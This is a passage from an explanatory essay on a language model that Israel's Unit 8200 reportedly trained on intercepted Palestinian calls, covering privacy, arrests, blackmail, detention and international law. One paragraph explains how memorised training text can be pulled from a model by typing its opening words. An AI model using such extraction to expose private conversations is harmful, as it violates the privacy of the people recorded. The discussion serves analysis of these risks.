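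Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, similarly objects that when officers approve targets in seconds, their approval reveals very little about who is being killed. Ben Daniel contributed to the joint investigation and is a fierce critic of the war, but the objection holds whatever one thinks of the war. To judge the reviews, an outsider would need to know how long they take, how many targets the reviewers reject, and whether they listen to the original recordings, and the officials gave Ben Kimon none of this information.

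Both accounts concern strikes, and neither shows how people use the Arabic model. Strikes have a formal approval procedure, but no source describes one for acting on a chatbot's answer. The only direct evidence of human review is that dialect specialists corrected the chatbot's work, and they may not see every answer. +972 Magazine reports that the smaller language models already let commanders read intercepted material in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. A commander who got the Arabic model's answers in the same way would have no way to notice a missing *ma*.

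## What does it mean for the people whose conversations were used?

Better transcription might protect Samir from a missing *ma*, but three objections to the Arabic model have little to do with its mistakes. Unit 8200 trained it on the private conversations of people who were not suspects. Officers could use it for much more than preventing attacks. And in the West Bank, where a vague suspicion can be enough to detain someone, it could lead to many more arrests.

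### Private conversations as training data

Zach Campbell, a senior technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine and its partners that the unit was taking highly personal information from people it did not suspect of any crime "to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion". The man who phones to say he is waiting outside the school has helped train the model on his dialect, and an officer may later use the model to search his calls. Nobody asked for his consent, and he cannot withdraw his words.

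Nadim Nashif, the director of 7amleh, called Palestinians "subjects in Israel's laboratory" and said that Israel uses these technologies to maintain an apartheid and occupation regime. Campbell's objection would apply to any government that trained a model this way, so readers can accept it even if they reject Nashif's description of Israeli rule.

Training alone may do little harm to any one caller, because one call among millions probably barely changes a model. Commercial developers also train on personal text without asking, but that is a weaker defense of the project, because much of their text comes from public web pages and the companies that collect it have no power to arrest people.

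Training can also expose what people said, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. If a model is trained on the same passage often enough, the rest of the passage becomes the most probable continuation of its opening words, so anyone who types the opening may get the whole passage back. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books.

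A casual phone call is much less likely to be memorized than Harry Potter, which appears on the internet in many copies. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 3 gigabytes, while 100 billion Arabic words would fill more than 100 gigabytes even after heavy compression. Most calls would therefore leave nothing that anyone could retrieve word for word. The model is more likely to have memorized text that recurs, such as a message that hundreds of people forwarded, or a name and phone number that appear together in many conversations.

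There is no public information about whether the Arabic model has memorised any of the conversations it was trained on. If it has, analysts who can already open the recordings would learn little from the memorised text. The risk is that this text would go with the model if it were copied to other units or agencies, and would remain in the model even if the recordings were erased.

The army has exposed Palestinians' data before. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) found military data on Gaza that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave the surnames of the largest extended families in each. The army had not answered Human Rights Watch's questions when the group published its findings that September. The data came from a different system, so the episode is evidence about how carefully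 the army handles data, not about the model.

### Activists, building and blackmail

The intelligence source who spoke about tracking human rights activists and Palestinian construction also told the reporters that AI enables "population control". The source said that with so much data, "you can direct it toward any purpose you choose".

The construction was in Area C, the roughly 60% of the West Bank where the Oslo accords of the 1990s left Israel in charge of security and civil affairs, including planning. Palestinians there need an Israeli permit to build but seldom get one, and the authorities demolish many houses built without one. A family that adds a room for a married son will probably discuss it on the phone. An officer who could ask a chatbot whether two men had met could also ask who in a village was buying cement. This would need no new technology, though no source has described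 anyone doing it with the Arabic model.

Older testimony suggests that Unit 8200 has used private information for purposes other than stopping attacks. In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of the unit wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, refusing to take part in further actions against Palestinians. In the letter, which the Institute for Palestine Studies reprinted as *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2014), they wrote that the law severely limits surveillance of Israeli citizens but gives Palestinians no such protection. They also said that the unit's information was used for political persecution and to recruit collaborators.

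Some Unit 8200 veterans said in anonymous testimonies, which appear in The Independent's *Ex-Israeli intelligence unit refuse 'to harm innocent Palestinians'*, that the unit looked for Palestinians who were gay or seriously ill so that Israel could pressure them into informing. One veteran remembered a recording used for training in the unit, in which an Israeli officer kept bringing up the cancer of a Palestinian's brother-in-law and said that Israel's hospitals were good. The veteran could not tell whether this was an offer or a threat.

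An IDF spokesman said that the intelligence corps had "no record that the specific violations raised in the letter ever took place", that the unit's work protects Israeli civilians, and that its training emphasises ethics. More than 200 other former soldiers and officers of the unit signed a reply saying that the letter dismayed them and that the unit had dealt seriously with ethical dilemmas, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter*. The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians* reports that the unit dismissed those who signed the refusal letter.

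The two groups of veterans don't necessarily contradict each other, since soldiers in such a large unit do different work. The refusers had little to gain and described practices they had seen or taken part in. A lack of records is weak evidence against them, because an officer who used someone's illness as leverage might not have written it down. But their accounts are anonymous and more than a decade old, and the two signatories whose service dates The Independent gives had left active duty by 2011. We can therefore learn from these accounts how officers could use a tool that finds private facts quickly, but not how they use one now.

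Finding someone to blackmail used to depend on a soldier happening to hear the right call. With a model that can process dialect, an officer could search for everyone in a town who had mentioned a sick child and a hospital permit.

### From angry words to arrests

Unit 8200 has used AI to analyse communications for about ten years, according to The Jerusalem Post. Two sources told +972 Magazine that the unit's smaller language models let the army search surveillance material for Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking". The same source said the army had also used language models to predict who might throw stones when soldiers enter a village to "demonstrate presence", an operation in which they go house to house, making arrests and intimidating residents.

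The results go to commanders in the West Bank, who can read the conversations in Hebrew and choose whom to arrest from a growing list. One source told +972 Magazine that people are sometimes arrested only because a division commander wants 100 arrests a month. If so, the software helps find people to meet a target that has already been set. Intelligence sources said these models, together with mass surveillance, had significantly increased the frequency of arrests.

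Many of those arrested can be held without charge or trial. Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for this administrative detention, which relies on undisclosed evidence and renewable orders of up to six months. Israel says the measure is preventive and that military judges review every order, but a detainee who can't see the evidence can hardly dispute it. If the evidence is a phone call, his lawyer can't point out that the transcript is missing a *ma* or that the speaker was joking.

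The sources considered the scale of arrests a more pressing problem in the West Bank than the models' accuracy. Suppose a man tells his cousin that he hates the soldiers at the checkpoint and wishes someone would teach them a lesson. A model that marks him as angry is correct. In the previous section's calculation, most people on the list were false alarms because real threats were rare. But if anger is enough to put someone on the list, most of the people on it may be correctly identified as angry, and the list will be far longer. Greater accuracy would then lead to more arrests, because the model would also find angry people it used to miss because of their slang.

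Israel held about 1,300 people in administrative detention at the start of October 2023 and about 3,500 in April 2025, according to HaMoked, an Israeli rights group that obtains data from the prison service. In November 2026 a Palestinian prisoners' office counted detention orders of two to six months against 95 people, according to Safa's *"إعلام الأسرى": الاحتلال يصدر أوامر اعتقال إداري بحق 95 أسيرًا فلسطينيًا* (2026). That number can't be compared with HaMoked's figures, which cover everyone in administrative detention.

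These figures don't measure the effect of the language models. Detentions rose steeply after the attack of 7 October 2023, when the army began mass arrests across the West Bank. The army had already been using AI on intercepted communications for years, so the main cause of the rise was probably the decision to arrest more people. The models may have made that decision easier to carry out, but measuring their effect would require knowing how many arrests began with a flagged conversation. The army has not published that number, and no one has linked an arrest to the Arabic model itself.

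### Speaking on a phone that someone may be listening to

Sarah Fathallah, who researches AI and surveillance, makes the most detailed argument about what this means for Palestinians. In her chapter *Captive Voices*, in the 2026 book *Digital Domination* by Al-Khatib, Bishara and colleagues, she follows a conversation through interception, storage, analysis and use. She argues that Israel has turned speaking into an "act of capture", because anything a Palestinian says may later serve as evidence. She identifies four uses for the conversations: training a language model, sending transcripts to military units, combining calls with other databases, and feeding systems that generate targets.

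Fathallah says she based her account on public sources, mainly in English and Arabic, because Israel keeps the system secret. For the Arabic model, she relies entirely on press reports that trace back to the joint investigation and the New York Times, so her chapter does not corroborate that reporting. It was also not written from a neutral position, because 7amleh (2026) published the book with Birzeit University, and 7amleh's director is among the critics quoted in the joint investigation.

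Fathallah goes further than her source in one place. The intelligence sources in the +972 Magazine article described the scale of arrests as the pressing issue, which reads as a concern. Fathallah writes that their most important objective was to keep adding suspects, regardless of accuracy. That would be an admission of intent, which the article does not contain.

The chapter is more useful for connecting facts that appear in separate reports. For example, Unit 8200 usually kept recordings on Microsoft's servers for about a month, though it could extend this. Fathallah points out that a training collection as large as the reported one suggests the unit kept much of what people said for longer. She also describes "noisy message", a system the unit developed after 2015 to scan Palestinians' text messages and rate how dangerous each one is. And she quotes an intelligence source who said that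 when officers want to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the stored calls are "where they find the excuse". This supports what sources told +972 Magazine about arrests, although the quote may come from one of the same people.

Her best evidence for the effect on daily life is a 2025 New York Magazine interview with a hospital administrator in Gaza. He avoided calling his brother in case the brother asked whether anyone had fired rockets nearby or whether the Israelis had arrived. An unseen listener might misread these questions, which families need to ask in a war. One interview can't show how common this is, but people who believe that someone, or some program, may be listening can behave this way without knowing about a particular model.

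### The security case

One argument for the tool is that no army has enough Arabic speakers to listen to the calls of millions of people. An attacker who belongs to no organisation may give only one warning, such as an unusually tender goodbye to his mother. A keyword search for weapons would miss that, but a model that understands dialect might catch it. The model might also recognise that another man's talk of "blowing up" was about his temper. The IDF has made a similar argument about its AI tools in general, telling the Associated Press that they make intelligence "more accurate and more effective". Some of the people under surveillance would benefit if that were true of the Arabic model.

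Israelis have a recent reason to want better warning of attacks. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages, and Unit 8200 failed to give an effective warning. A shortage of intelligence was not the main problem. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

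A chatbot could have helped the analyst by gathering every other conversation that matched the plan, but it could not have made the colonel believe the answer. The failure is therefore a reasonable argument for tools that connect scattered evidence about armed groups, but it does little to justify searching the West Bank for people who sound angry.

+972 Magazine reports that the CIA has developed a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and that British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models. The CIA's tool analyses publicly available information, so it doesn't raise the same privacy objection as Unit 8200's model. Former British and American security officials told the joint investigation's reporters that Israel takes greater risks than their countries in building AI into intelligence analysis. A former Western spy chief said that Israel's use of Palestinians' communications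 let it apply AI in ways "that would not be acceptable" elsewhere, according to The Jerusalem Post.

These former officials know how their own agencies work, but they are anonymous and have an interest in making them look restrained. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was recording nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keeping the audio for up to 30 days. Western agencies have thus also collected whole populations' calls. The clearer difference is that the United States does not govern the Bahamas, and no American commander there can pick a caller from a list and send soldiers to their home that night.

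### Does the right to privacy apply?

Israel ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1991. Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence, but whether it protects a Palestinian in Hebron is disputed.

Under Article 2, a state owes the covenant's rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Israel argues that a person must meet both conditions, that the West Bank and Gaza are outside its territory, and that the law of armed conflict applies there instead. The International Court of Justice rejected this reading in its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. The court found that the covenant's drafters had not meant to free states from their obligations when they exercise jurisdiction abroad, so the covenant binds Israel in the occupied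 territories. The court confirmed this view in another advisory opinion in July 2024. Advisory opinions are not binding, and Israel has not changed its position.

The court's reasoning is more convincing. Under Israel's interpretation, an army could govern millions of people for decades without owing them any of the covenant's rights, as long as it did not annex their land.

Even if the covenant applies, it allows some surveillance. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, requires any interference with privacy to be necessary in the particular case and proportionate to its aim. Human Rights Watch concludes that Israel's collection of data in Gaza appears to violate the right to privacy, but accepts that the laws of war may change what counts as arbitrary interference once fighting begins.

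Recording a suspect's calls could easily pass this test, but training a model on everyone's calls is harder to justify. The army could argue that it had no alternative because the public collections of Palestinian speech are tiny, but it could have paid volunteers to record conversations. It has never explained why a useful model would need 100 billion words. Whether the training is proportionate also depends on what the model is for. A court might accept some loss of privacy to prevent a bombing, but probably not to find unlicensed building work.

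Administrative detention has a different legal position because, when Israel ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it declared a state of emergency and suspended its obligations on personal liberty (Article 9) as far as its security measures required. It did not suspend its obligations on privacy (Article 17). The Fourth Geneva Convention also lets an occupying power intern people for "imperative reasons of security", a standard that an angry phone call would seldom meet.

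European data protection law offers another route, because it covers companies that process data in Europe, wherever the people concerned live. Fathallah reports that in December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft for processing Palestinians' recorded calls unlawfully. A ruling could hold Microsoft responsible for its part, but it would probably not affect a model that Unit 8200 runs on its own closed network, or the recordings, which the unit reportedly moved off the European servers within days of the August 2025 investigation.
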